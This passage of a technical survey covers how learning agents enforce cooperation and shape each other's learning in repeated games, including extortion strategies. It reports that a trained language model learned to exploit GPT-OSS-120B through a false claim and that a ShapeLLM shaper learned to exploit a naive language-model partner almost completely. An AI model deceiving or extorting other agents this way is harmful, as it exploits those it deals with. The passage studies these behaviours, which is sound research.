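The punishment lasts one block however much the partner gained by defecting. An agent that notices a defection keeps cooperating until the block ends, so its partner can defect throughout one block, accept punishment in the next, and start again. If neighbouring blocks have nearly the same length, this earns the partner about −1 a round in the running example, the same as cooperating. If a lone defector earned 0.5 instead of 0, the partner would average about −0.75, more than it would by cooperating. This is a gap in the proof, which assumes that the partner earns only the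 cooperative payoff in the block where it defects. Punishing for more blocks when the temptation is larger, as the Foolproof retaliation formula does with stages, would close the gap.

An agent usually can't verify its partner's algorithm, so the experimental version of L-TFT uses a statistical test. The agent keeps two explanations of its partner's recent moves. One is the sequence of policies that a cooperative learner would have followed, which the agent works out by applying the cooperative updates itself. The other is whatever sequence of policies fits the moves best. The agent then does the following:

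1. It draws 20 pairs of states and actions at random from the last 200, allowing repeats.
2. It computes how much better the cooperative explanation predicts them,
$$\Delta = \sum \log P_{\text{coop}}(a \mid s) - \sum \log P_{\text{fit}}(a \mid s).$$
3. It repeats this 50 times and takes the 95th percentile of $\Delta$.
4. It punishes if the average of this percentile over the last 20 steps is below zero.

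Statisticians call this kind of resampling bootstrapping. The agent accuses its partner only if nearly all the samples count against cooperation, which makes the test lenient. Suppose a cooperative learner would defect in 5% of rounds and the partner defects in 10%. Each cooperation in a sample then adds $\ln(0.95/0.90) \approx 0.05$ to $\Delta$, and each defection subtracts $\ln(0.10/0.05) \approx 0.69$. A sample counts against cooperation if it contains at least two defections. Only 61% of samples do, so the agent doesn't accuse the partner, even though it is cheating. By the same calculation, the partner would have to defect in nearly 30% of rounds before 95% of the samples counted against cooperation.

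In a prisoner's dilemma with the running example's payoffs and some random noise, two L-TFT agents converged to mutual cooperation. Against a selfish policy-gradient learner, L-TFT detected the defections and retaliated. This protected L-TFT, but the learner didn't start cooperating, so both players ended up defecting.

In the Coin Game, two L-TFT agents learned to pick up only their own coins, while two standard learners failed to cooperate. When L-TFT played a standard learner, it pushed the learner's payoff below what a standard learner earns against another, but L-TFT's own payoff was also very low.

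L-TFT was given its partner's learning rate in these experiments. Another version, for the prisoner's dilemma, searches for the rate that best explains the partner's moves. Even when the rate is known, the test can wrongly classify a cooperator as a defector. If the cooperative explanation gives a move a probability of one in 10,000, that move alone lowers the explanation's log-likelihood by about 9, which can outweigh the rest of the sample. And if two routes to a coin are equally good, a partner that takes the unexpected one looks like a defector. Clifton and Riché reduced both problems by keeping the policies fairly random, and they report that the algorithms needed a fair amount of tuning.

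### Measuring what the partner gained

An agent can treat both routes to the coin alike if it judges moves by their value. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, do this with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). The agent first trains in self-play, once with each player maximising its own reward and once with both maximising the total. This gives it a defecting policy and a cooperative one. It then meets an unknown partner for a single long game and keeps a running tally:

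1. If the partner's action differs from the cooperative policy's, the agent simulates two sets of games. One set starts with the partner's actual action and the other with the cooperative action, and everyone cooperates afterwards.
2. It adds the difference in the partner's average reward to the tally.
3. If the tally exceeds a threshold, the agent defects for just long enough to cost the partner more than $\alpha$ times the tally, where $\alpha > 1$.
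4. It resets the tally to zero and returns to cooperation.

In the running example, defecting on a cooperator adds 1 to the tally. With a threshold of 8 and $\alpha = 1.5$, the cheat that defects in 10% of rounds triggers punishment after about 90 rounds, and the honest explorer that defects in 5% does so after about 180. Both then face 14 rounds of defection, since the punishment must reduce the partner's payoff by more than $1.5 \times 9 = 13.5$ points. The agent therefore punishes a partner in proportion to its gains, without working out why the partner defected. In larger games, random moves often reduce the explorer's own payoff. This lowers the tally, so an honest explorer may never reach the threshold.

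Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, with exact values and no noise, even a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever amTFT cooperates. The proof assumes that the defecting policies form an equilibrium even over a limited period. It also requires that, from every state, mutual cooperation is worth more to the partner than mutual defection by over $d^*/\delta$, where $d^*$ is the largest gain from one deviation and $\delta$ is the discount factor. In the running example this becomes

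$$\frac{1}{1-\delta} > \frac{1}{\delta},$$

or $\delta > 1/2$, essentially the same patience that the grim trigger needs. A partner that always defects can still exploit amTFT a little each time it returns to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising $\alpha$ after each punishment to limit this.

They tested amTFT in Coins, their version of the Coin Game. Two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each per game, compared with 68 for two pure cooperators and 2 for two defectors. Against a defector, amTFT scored −14, while a pure cooperator scored −56. A partner that cooperated with amTFT scored 65, while one that defected scored 32. A version of grim trigger that treated every unexpected action as a defection scored only 2 against a copy of itself, because it responded to harmless differences with permanent defection.

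In another experiment, a fixed "teacher" played Coins with a selfish deep-learning agent that started from scratch. The learner came to grab every coin whether the teacher always cooperated or always defected. With amTFT as the teacher, the learner came to cooperate, and both players earned more. The learner had many games to discover that grabbing coins led to punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat the experiment in a version of the video game Pong because training became unstable.

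### Watching only one's own rewards

To run this tally, the agent must see its partner's actions and predict their effects. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, use only the agent's own rewards. Their method, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), has the agent cooperate while its average reward stays above

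$$T = (1-\alpha)\rho_{CC} + \alpha\rho_{CD}$$

and defect otherwise. Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when it cooperates with a defector, and $\alpha$ sets how lenient it is.

In the running example, $\rho_{CC}=-1$ and $\rho_{CD}=-3$. An agent that always cooperates averages $-1-2x$ if its partner defects in a fraction $x$ of rounds, so it tolerates any rate of defection below $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.075$, the threshold is an average of −1.15. The honest explorer leaves the agent at −1.1, above the threshold, so the agent keeps cooperating in the long run. The cheat would lower the agent's average to −1.2 if the agent always cooperated, so the agent defects in about 5% of rounds, which brings its average back to −1.15. This cuts the cheat's average from −0.9 to −1, which is what it would earn by always cooperating.

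Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a partner that keeps the agent's long-run average reward below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. But the theorem doesn't limit what a partner can gain by staying just within the agent's tolerance. A partner that defects in 7% of rounds earns −0.93 and leaves the agent with −1.14, without being punished. The method also has no general guarantee against a partner that wants to harm the agent even at its own expense.

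A partner can restore cooperation by raising the agent's average again, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". After 100 rounds of mutual defection in the running example, the partner would have to cooperate for 74 rounds while the agent still defected, and would earn −3 in each.

Early averages are noisy, so in practice the agent simulates 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector. For each step, it sets a threshold on total reward so far, using a low percentile of the rewards in the cooperative games instead of their average. This allows for bad luck and for partners whose cooperative policies differ slightly from its own.

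Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in Fishery, where two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Each fish is young when it appears and matures as it swims across. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so cooperators let the young fish pass. CCC kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

They also compared CCC with amTFT in a version of Pong where scoring a point earns a player 1 and costs the other 2. In a riskier version, scoring costs the other player 20 points with 10% probability and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is the same. In the table, "safety" is the agent's score against a defector minus a defector's score against the same partner. "Incentive" is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting.

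| Agent | Safety, ordinary Pong | Incentive, ordinary Pong | Safety, risky Pong | Incentive, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| amTFT | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| CCC | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

CCC did slightly better than amTFT in ordinary Pong and needs far less computation. But in the risky version, players gained by defecting against CCC. After a defector scores ten points there, there is still a 35% chance that the agent has lost no points, so CCC detects the defection too late from its rewards. amTFT still worked because it responds to the expected effect of a move. CCC would have time to respond in a long enough game, but these games lasted only 1,000 steps.

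CCC and amTFT both learn offline. The agent practises both sides of the game and uses both players' rewards to learn the cooperative policy. An agent that starts in an unknown game has no simulator for this practice, or for the simulated games used to set CCC's threshold and amTFT's tally.

### Learning how the partner responds

In October, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that learns during play. The agent sees the state, both players' actions and its own rewards, but not its partner's rewards. It trains a neural network to predict, from the partner's past behaviour, how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take.

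The agent estimates its partner's interests by imagining that they had swapped places. If $Q(s,a,b)$ is the value to the agent of playing $a$ while its partner plays $b$, and $\hat b(a)$ is the predicted response to $a$, the cooperative value is

$$Q^C(s,a,b) = Q(s,a,b) + w\,Q(s,\hat b(a),a).$$

The second term is what the agent would earn in its partner's position, and $w$ is its weight. For punishment, the agent subtracts this term instead of adding it. It learns a cooperative policy and a punishing policy from these two values at the same time.

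With $w=1$ in the running example, the agent cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. If it expects cooperation, cooperating is worth $-1-1=-2$ and defecting $0-3=-3$. If it expects defection, cooperating is worth $-3+0=-3$ and defecting $-2-2=-4$. The cooperative policy alone is therefore easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and gives 4 for defecting on a cooperator, it received 0.7 a round against a standard selfish learner, which received 3.7.

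To prevent this, the agent keeps a tally $G_t$ of disappointments and switches to punishment for a fixed number of steps when the tally passes a threshold:

$$G_t = \max\{0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t\}.$$

$\delta_t$ is the value the agent would expect if its partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value given what the partner actually did. Suppose that policy still defects in 5% of rounds because the agent explores. Counting only the current round's payoffs in the running example, each defection by the partner then adds 1.9 to the tally and each cooperation subtracts 0.1. The tally has no upward trend with an honest partner that also defects in 5% of rounds, but it rises by an average of 0.1 per round with the 10% cheat. With a threshold of 10, the cheat triggers punishment after about 90 rounds on average and the honest partner after roughly 600. Since the tally can't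 fall below zero, a partner can't cooperate in advance to offset later defections.

Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a learner trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. Both learned at the same time. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. The table gives the two players' combined reward per round.

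| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with the switching agent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game. Players earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. Players can also zap each other, which puts the target out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14. PPO and the purely cooperative agent earned a combined 18, while PPO and the switching agent earned 16, though these results varied enough between runs to overlap. The switching agent did get PPO to clean more, but it also tried to zap about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 when cooperative agents played each other. Punishment doesn't solve the players' main difficulty,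 which was dividing the work.

Swapping places works only if the players want similar things. Morri and colleagues found that two cooperative agents still reached the best total when their payoffs differed in size but kept the same order. But in the games behind Brafman and Tennenholtz's impossibility proof for hidden rewards, an agent that judged its partner's payoffs by its own would be wrong. The method also handles only two players, and the researchers tuned it separately for each environment, which a designer can't do for an unknown game. They tested the switching rule only against PPO, and no partner learned specifically to stay below the rule's threshold.

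### Recovering when monitoring fails

The information that agents use to judge each other may be wrong. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* covers both this case and mistakes by the agents. It requires that, after any finite period in which agents behave arbitrarily and receive false signals, no agent gains by departing from its algorithm.

The paper constructs such an equilibrium for repeated auctions. Each bidder knows its own valuation of the item but not the others' valuations. In every round the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and tied bidders have an equal chance of winning. Afterwards everyone learns only the winning bid and how many bidders made it. Each bidder bids 1 more than the highest rival bid it has seen within its memory, but if its valuation is above 1, it always bids at least 1 below that valuation. If it has seen no rival bid above 1, it lowers its bid by 1, to a minimum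 of 1. With valuations of 7 and 5, the bids rise together from 1 to 4. The bidder with the valuation of 7 then wins every round at 5, for a profit of 2.

Whether the rule works depends on how much the bidders remember. If they remember only the last round, the second bidder in this example can repeat the bids 1, 1, 3. The first bidder lowers its bid after rounds in which the second bidder bids 1, so the second bidder wins every third round and averages a payoff of 2/3 instead of 0. If the bidders remember every round, an early mistake does permanent damage. Suppose the valuations are 7 and 3 and the second bidder mistakenly bids 5 in the first round. The first bidder then bids 6 forever, although 3 would be enough to win.

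The paper proves that the rule is a robust learning equilibrium if memory grows without limit but every observation eventually drops out of it. Remembering the most recent half of the rounds satisfies both conditions. If a fault ends by round 1,000, the bidders forget it soon after round 2,000. They never have to decide whether a rival's high bid was a mistake or a deviation, because they respond to both in the same way.

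The auction makes this easier than in a social dilemma, because outbidding a rival both serves the bidder's interest and stops the rival from profiting. The theorem also requires the faults to end. An agent that misreads 5% of its partner's moves forever would still need a way to tell those errors from cheating.

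## Agents that learn to influence each other's learning

The retaliating agents described so far follow rules that their designers wrote. An agent can also learn to retaliate by maximising its own reward, if its training counts the effect of its behaviour on what its partner learns. In the running example, the agent gains 1 by defecting, but it loses 2 in every later round in which the partner, having learned from that defection, defects instead of cooperating. Choosing behaviour with its effect on the partner's learning in mind is called opponent shaping.

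### Anticipating the partner's next step

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces the idea to Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the agent's policy, $\phi$ those of its partner's policy, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their payoffs. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes $\theta$ in whatever direction raises $V_1$ and treats $\phi$ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take the learning step $\Delta\phi = \alpha\nabla_\phi V_2(\theta,\phi)$ and tries to raise $V_1(\theta,\phi+\Delta\phi)$. To a first approximation, it moves in the direction

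$$\nabla_\theta V_1 + \alpha\,(\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi V_2)\,\nabla_\phi V_1 .$$

The added term multiplies the agent's influence on the partner's next step by the value of that step to the agent.

Suppose that in the running example the agent cooperates with probability $x$ after its partner cooperates and with probability $y$ after its partner defects, while the partner cooperates at a steady rate $q$. The partner's average payoff changes with $q$ at the rate $2(x-y)-1$, so the partner learns to cooperate more only if $x-y$ exceeds 1/2. An ordinary learner lowers both $x$ and $y$, because cooperating always costs it something now. LOLA's gradients are

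$$\text{for } x:\; -q + 2\alpha(2-x+y), \qquad \text{for } y:\; -(1-q) - 2\alpha(2-x+y).$$

If $q=0.2$, $\alpha=0.1$ and the agent initially ignores its partner's moves ($x=y$), these are 0.2 and −1.2. The agent therefore returns cooperation more often and forgives defection less often, moving towards tit-for-tat.

To compute the added term, a LOLA agent needs its partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, none of which it has when it meets a stranger in an unknown game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adds that estimates of the second derivatives are noisy and that LOLA considers only the immediate effect on the partner's updates.

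### Treating the partner's learning as a game

In 2022, Lu and colleagues avoided these derivatives with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which treats the partner's learning as a larger game where each move covers a whole episode of the original one. The state consists of both players' current policies, and the agent's move is to choose its next policy. The agent's reward is what it earns in the episode, and the partner's learning determines the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this game without a model of how the partner learns. However, the agent may still need a lot of information about both players. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that an M-FOS agent observes both players' policies in matrix games and both players' rewards in the Coin Game.

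*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two levels with a single agent that has a long memory. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, the agent and a learning partner play 16 games in parallel, in episodes of 10 rounds. After each episode, the partner updates its policy using all 16 games. The agent updates its policy only after 20 episodes, but it remembers the earlier episodes of each game, so it can respond as its partner changes.

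The method, COALA-PG, needs no higher derivatives because the partner's learning steps take place inside the sampled experience. The agent simply makes its moves more or less likely according to the rewards that followed, including rewards that came after the partner had learned. With $B$ parallel games, a move in game $b$ gets the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}R^{b}_{\text{now}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}R^{b'}_{\text{later}},$$

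where $R^{b}_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's remaining reward in the current episode of game $b$ and $R^{b'}_{\text{later}}$ is its reward from all later episodes of game $b'$. The second term covers every game because the partner learns from all of them together and then uses its new policy in each.

Suppose defecting once gives the agent a reward of 1 now but teaches the partner to act in a way that lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 in each of the 16 games. The net credit is $1/16-0.1$, or about −0.04, so the agent learns not to defect. M-FOS leaves out the factor $1/B$ (here 1/16) in the first term, so its credit would be $1-0.1=0.9$, which encourages defection.

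Meulemans and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate is correct on average for partners whose learning rule stays fixed. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches cooperation or that the trained agent is safe.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, the agents learned to extort naive learners, which treat their partner's policy as fixed. An extortioner rewards its partner's cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile and keeps most of the gain. Press and Dyson described such strategies in 2012.

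In the running example, an agent can do this by never cooperating after its partner defects ($y=0$) and cooperating with probability $x$ after its partner cooperates. Compared with mutual defection, the agent then gains $(2-x)q$ per round and its partner gains $(2x-1)q$. At $x=1$, which is tit-for-tat, they gain equally. At $x=0.6$, the agent gains seven times as much as its partner. If the partner always cooperates, it then gets −1.8 per round and the agent gets −0.6, which is better for the agent than the −1 from mutual cooperation.

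The extorted learner still meets the safety standard, because its payoff of −1.8 is above its security value of −2. But it fails to deter exploitation, since its partner earns more by extorting it than by cooperating. The bandit learners described earlier would defect against the extortioner, because they ignore how it reacts. A learner that notices these reactions can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but the same ability lets others extort it.

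A short calculation shows what happens when two extortioners meet. Suppose both open by cooperating, never cooperate after a defection, and return cooperation with probabilities $x$ and $x'$. Cooperation eventually dies out, and by then the first agent's total gain over constant mutual defection is

$$\frac{1-x+2x'}{1-xx'} .$$

This rises with $x$ when $x'$ is above 1/2, so each extortioner then benefits from becoming more generous, because cooperation lasts longer. At $x=x'=0.6$ each gains 2.5 points in total, and at 0.9 each gains 10. But if $x'$ is below 1/2, the agent does better by lowering $x$, so two agents that start near constant defection stay there.

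Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, which used the running example's payoffs with 2 added to each. Agents that had learned to extort naive learners began to cooperate when they trained against each other. In a mixed group, naive learners gave the agents a reason to stop defecting, and encounters with other learning-aware agents pushed them from extortion to cooperation. In groups without naive learners, the agents kept defecting against each other.

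This also explains when LOLA cooperates. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking some number of naive learning steps, starting from the partner's actual policy. With only a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles another LOLA agent, and the pair learns to cooperate. With 20 steps, it resembles a naive learner, so both agents learn extortion and do badly against each other. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, it extorted the learner successfully.

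COALA-PG agents with memory-based neural networks extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other without being told which kind of partner they faced. Agents with the same network ended up defecting when trained with the M-FOS rule. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation with M-FOS in a simpler setting with policy tables and exact payoffs.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG on CleanUp-lite, the apple-picking game described earlier. COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. These partners earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, so being shaped isn't always harmful. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the other methods did.

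### Learning to adapt within one game

Meulemans and colleagues' method still needed designers to supply the naive learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) replaced them with partners that don't learn at all. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a randomly chosen fixed policy that responded only to the previous round. The games lasted 100 rounds, and the agents had to work out from play whom they were facing.

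The varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game, with no change to its network's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. To another agent, such a partner looks like a fast naive learner. Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in steps:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed policies. It learned to identify each one and switch to the best response within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion and took the larger share of the reward.
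3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

They ran all these experiments with two training methods. Actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the rest of the game and then favours moves with better predicted outcomes. In the running example's units, the extortioner in step 2 averaged about −0.75 with A2C and −1.1 with PPI. The PPI extortioner therefore got more than its victim but slightly less than it would have from mutual cooperation.

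With the full mix of partners, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate across 10 runs. They ended up defecting against each other when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed policies or told each agent at the start whom it was facing. An agent that already knows its partner's policy has no need to adapt during the game, so other agents have no adaptation to shape.

The last step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. The paper proves only that PPI has resting points at which each agent's predictions match the play that results from them. These points need not be cooperative or safe.

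### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, builds reciprocity into the learning update. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average move in the same situation. Let $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ be the advantages of the moves in round $t$ for the agent and its partner. The agent gives its own move the credit

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k .$$

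The sum measures how well recent rounds went for the agent. The update favours moves that help the partner if those rounds went well, and moves that hurt the partner if they went badly. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this effect.

In the running example this produces tit-for-tat. Suppose both players currently choose at random, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and only the current and previous rounds count. The average credit for cooperating is then:

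| Previous round | Credit for cooperating now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.31 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | −2.93 |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | 1.93 |
| Both defected | −1.31 |

Cooperating gets positive credit exactly when the partner has just cooperated.

The update needs the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards, but only during training. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) gives a version for larger groups that sums the term over all partners.

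Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the method to language models in November 2025. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three of their games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. The prompt calls the actions A and B, so that a model can't simply recall the game from its training data.
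- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide three kinds of items, each worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both know all the values. Each player states how much to keep. If they ask for too much in total, they share in proportion to their requests.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange a message before making their requests, and they see each other's hands afterwards.

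In the two splitting games, the players do best by giving each item to whoever values it more.

Piche and colleagues mainly used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it eight times on each game. The agents played copies of themselves, including older versions, which kept their partners varied. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first-named player's score first. The cooperators and greedy agents were fixed programs in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split they were language models, with the cooperators trained to maximise the total reward and the greedy agents trained to maximise their own.

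| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| A cooperator and a greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The agent loses little to a greedy partner. That partner earns 86.5, whereas a copy of the agent would earn 109.8 in its place, so the partner has no incentive to be greedy. The greedy partner still finishes slightly ahead of the agent, so the agent narrowly fails the relative standard. The agent also takes advantage of unconditional cooperators, who earn less than it does in both games.

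Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent to earn as much as it could against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split, and it learned to cooperate. The same kind of training had exposed weaknesses in other models. An agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, began to profit after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, although Piche and colleagues ran it only once.

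This is good evidence that the trained agent resists a learning exploiter, but the training is unreliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. With another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The strength of the added term, $\beta$, also needs tuning. If it is too small, the agents become greedy, and if it is too large, they can increase the term by making moves that hurt themselves.

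### Steering a language model that keeps learning

A month earlier, Garcia Segura and colleagues had shown that one language model can steer another's learning to its own advantage. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS by giving the shaper a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. The naive partner updates after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updates only after five. Both are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and each move is a single token.

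| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper was therefore defecting almost all the time while its partner kept cooperating. This is worse than extortion, since the partner got far less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. The shaper cooperated at first and then gradually stopped. By the end the partner hardly ever defected, so it probably had little chance to learn that defecting would earn it a higher reward.

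The result held whether the partner started out more or less cooperative. Giving one naive learner a record of past outcomes didn't reproduce it in the prisoner's dilemma. But Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation, and larger models may be harder to steer.

The same algorithm can also help its partner. In a Stag Hunt, a shaper and its partner got 3.96 each, while two naive learners averaged 1.30 each. In a prisoner's dilemma that paid the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation, the shaper got 5.88 and its partner 2.86. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but that made it best for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defected. The reward-sharing teams described earlier had the same weakness.

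These results are consistent with those for Advantage Alignment, because the victim here was a naive learner that kept updating, while Piche and colleagues froze their agent before attacking it. A frozen agent that plays tit-for-tat can't learn to accept a bad deal. But freezing the weights isn't enough if the agent still adapts in context, as Weis and colleagues' extorted agent did. Language models can adapt this way too, so freezing a model's weights doesn't rule out extortion.

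### How strong the safety evidence is

None of these experiments measured every standard of safety. The table shows what each one tested and proved.

| Work | What the scores measure | Partner trained to exploit the agent | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues | Reward with naive learners and in self-play | No dedicated exploiter, but M-FOS agents became cooperative when they trained together | The gradient estimate is correct on average |
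| Weis and colleagues | Cooperation between learning agents, best responses to fixed policies | Yes, and it succeeded against the agent from step 1 | PPI training has resting points |
| Piche and colleagues | Losses to greedy partners, gain from being greedy, self-play | Yes, and it learned to cooperate | No safety guarantee |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | The shaper's gain over a naive learner | No | No safety guarantee |

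The strongest test of safety is therefore the one by Piche and colleagues, which covers one type of exploiter in one game. Their exploiter maximised its reward against a fixed opponent. Unlike the ShapeLLM shaper, it didn't try to influence an opponent that was still learning.

Lee and colleagues made exploiters part of training in November 2026. Their method, DUOS, learns an update rule, a neural network that adjusts the agent's policy after each match. After training, the rule needs only the agent's own payoff table and what the agent sees in play, including its partner's moves. In each of six training rounds, they train a new exploiter that can see the agent's current policy and add it to the partners that the rule trains against. DUOS had the best average score in a tournament of shaping methods across five games, and also in self-play. But an agent can have a high average score and still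 lose heavily to a particular partner. Cooperation in self-play is also partly built in, because training credits both copies with the average of their payoffs.

An advantage of these methods is that they require little of an unfamiliar partner. The partner doesn't need the same algorithm, a shared random seed or an agreed schedule for exploring. Once trained, COALA-PG and Advantage Alignment agents don't need to see the partner's rewards either. They have no hand-written test for defection that a partner could learn to evade by cheating just below its threshold. They can also handle situations that are hard to describe in a payoff table, such as negotiation in ordinary language.

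They also scale to large neural networks. Each run of Trust-and-Split with Advantage Alignment took about 48 hours on a single GPU. By contrast, Piche and colleagues consider LOLA impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. It is less certain that these methods scale to large groups. In a ten-agent donation game, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that agents using reputation and gossip clearly outperformed LOLA and another shaping method in self-play.

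The weak guarantees are a more serious problem because the same training can produce either a cooperator or an extortioner. A COALA-PG agent uses the same policy to cooperate with other COALA-PG agents and to extort naive learners, so testing it only against copies of itself would miss the extortion. What the agent learns depends on its training partners and the rewards, and a designer can't be sure that strangers will resemble those partners.

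Shaping also requires a lot of training. Meulemans and colleagues' settings for training a COALA-PG agent against naive learners amount to about 1.2 billion rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and repeatedly introduce new partners. This is feasible in a simulator, but an agent that meets a stranger in an unknown game can't reset the stranger after failing to influence it.

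## Deploying a learning agent among agents built by others

Another agent's developer chose its algorithm, perhaps after guessing which agents it would meet. Brafman and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a move in a game between designers. Clifton and Riché adopt this view and distinguish two games. In the base game, the agents act and earn rewards. In the learning game, the people or firms behind them (the principals) each submit an algorithm and receive its long-run average reward. The learning equilibrium defined earlier is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game, so two copies of an algorithm can reach a Nash equilibrium of the base game without forming a learning equilibrium.

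The running example shows what designers face. The table gives the long-run average of each row's algorithm against each column's.

| | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Always defect | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection exactly when the agent meets more retaliators than unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperation never earns more than tit-for-tat, but it earns the same if nobody defects. Designers in a population without defectors therefore lose nothing by leaving out retaliation, but if enough of them leave it out, defecting becomes the best choice.

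### What designers would have to agree on

The enforcement schemes described earlier work only if the designers have settled several matters in advance.

| What they must settle | Who would agree | Who would object or cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of joint welfare | Everyone, if the game is symmetric and the players can take turns or toss a shared coin | In other games, whoever gets less under the chosen measure |
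| A rule for choosing among equally good plans | Designers who only need their agents to match | A designer whose agent gets the worse role, unless roles rotate |
| A way to recognise exploration | Designers whose agents explore honestly | A cheat would agree, then defect whenever exploration is allowed |
| Limits on punishment | Designers who expect mistakes and faulty software | Designers who expect persistent exploiters |

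Clifton and Riché point out that principals can agree on a measure of welfare before they know the environment. That may also be the easiest time to agree, since nobody knows yet whose agent the measure will favour.

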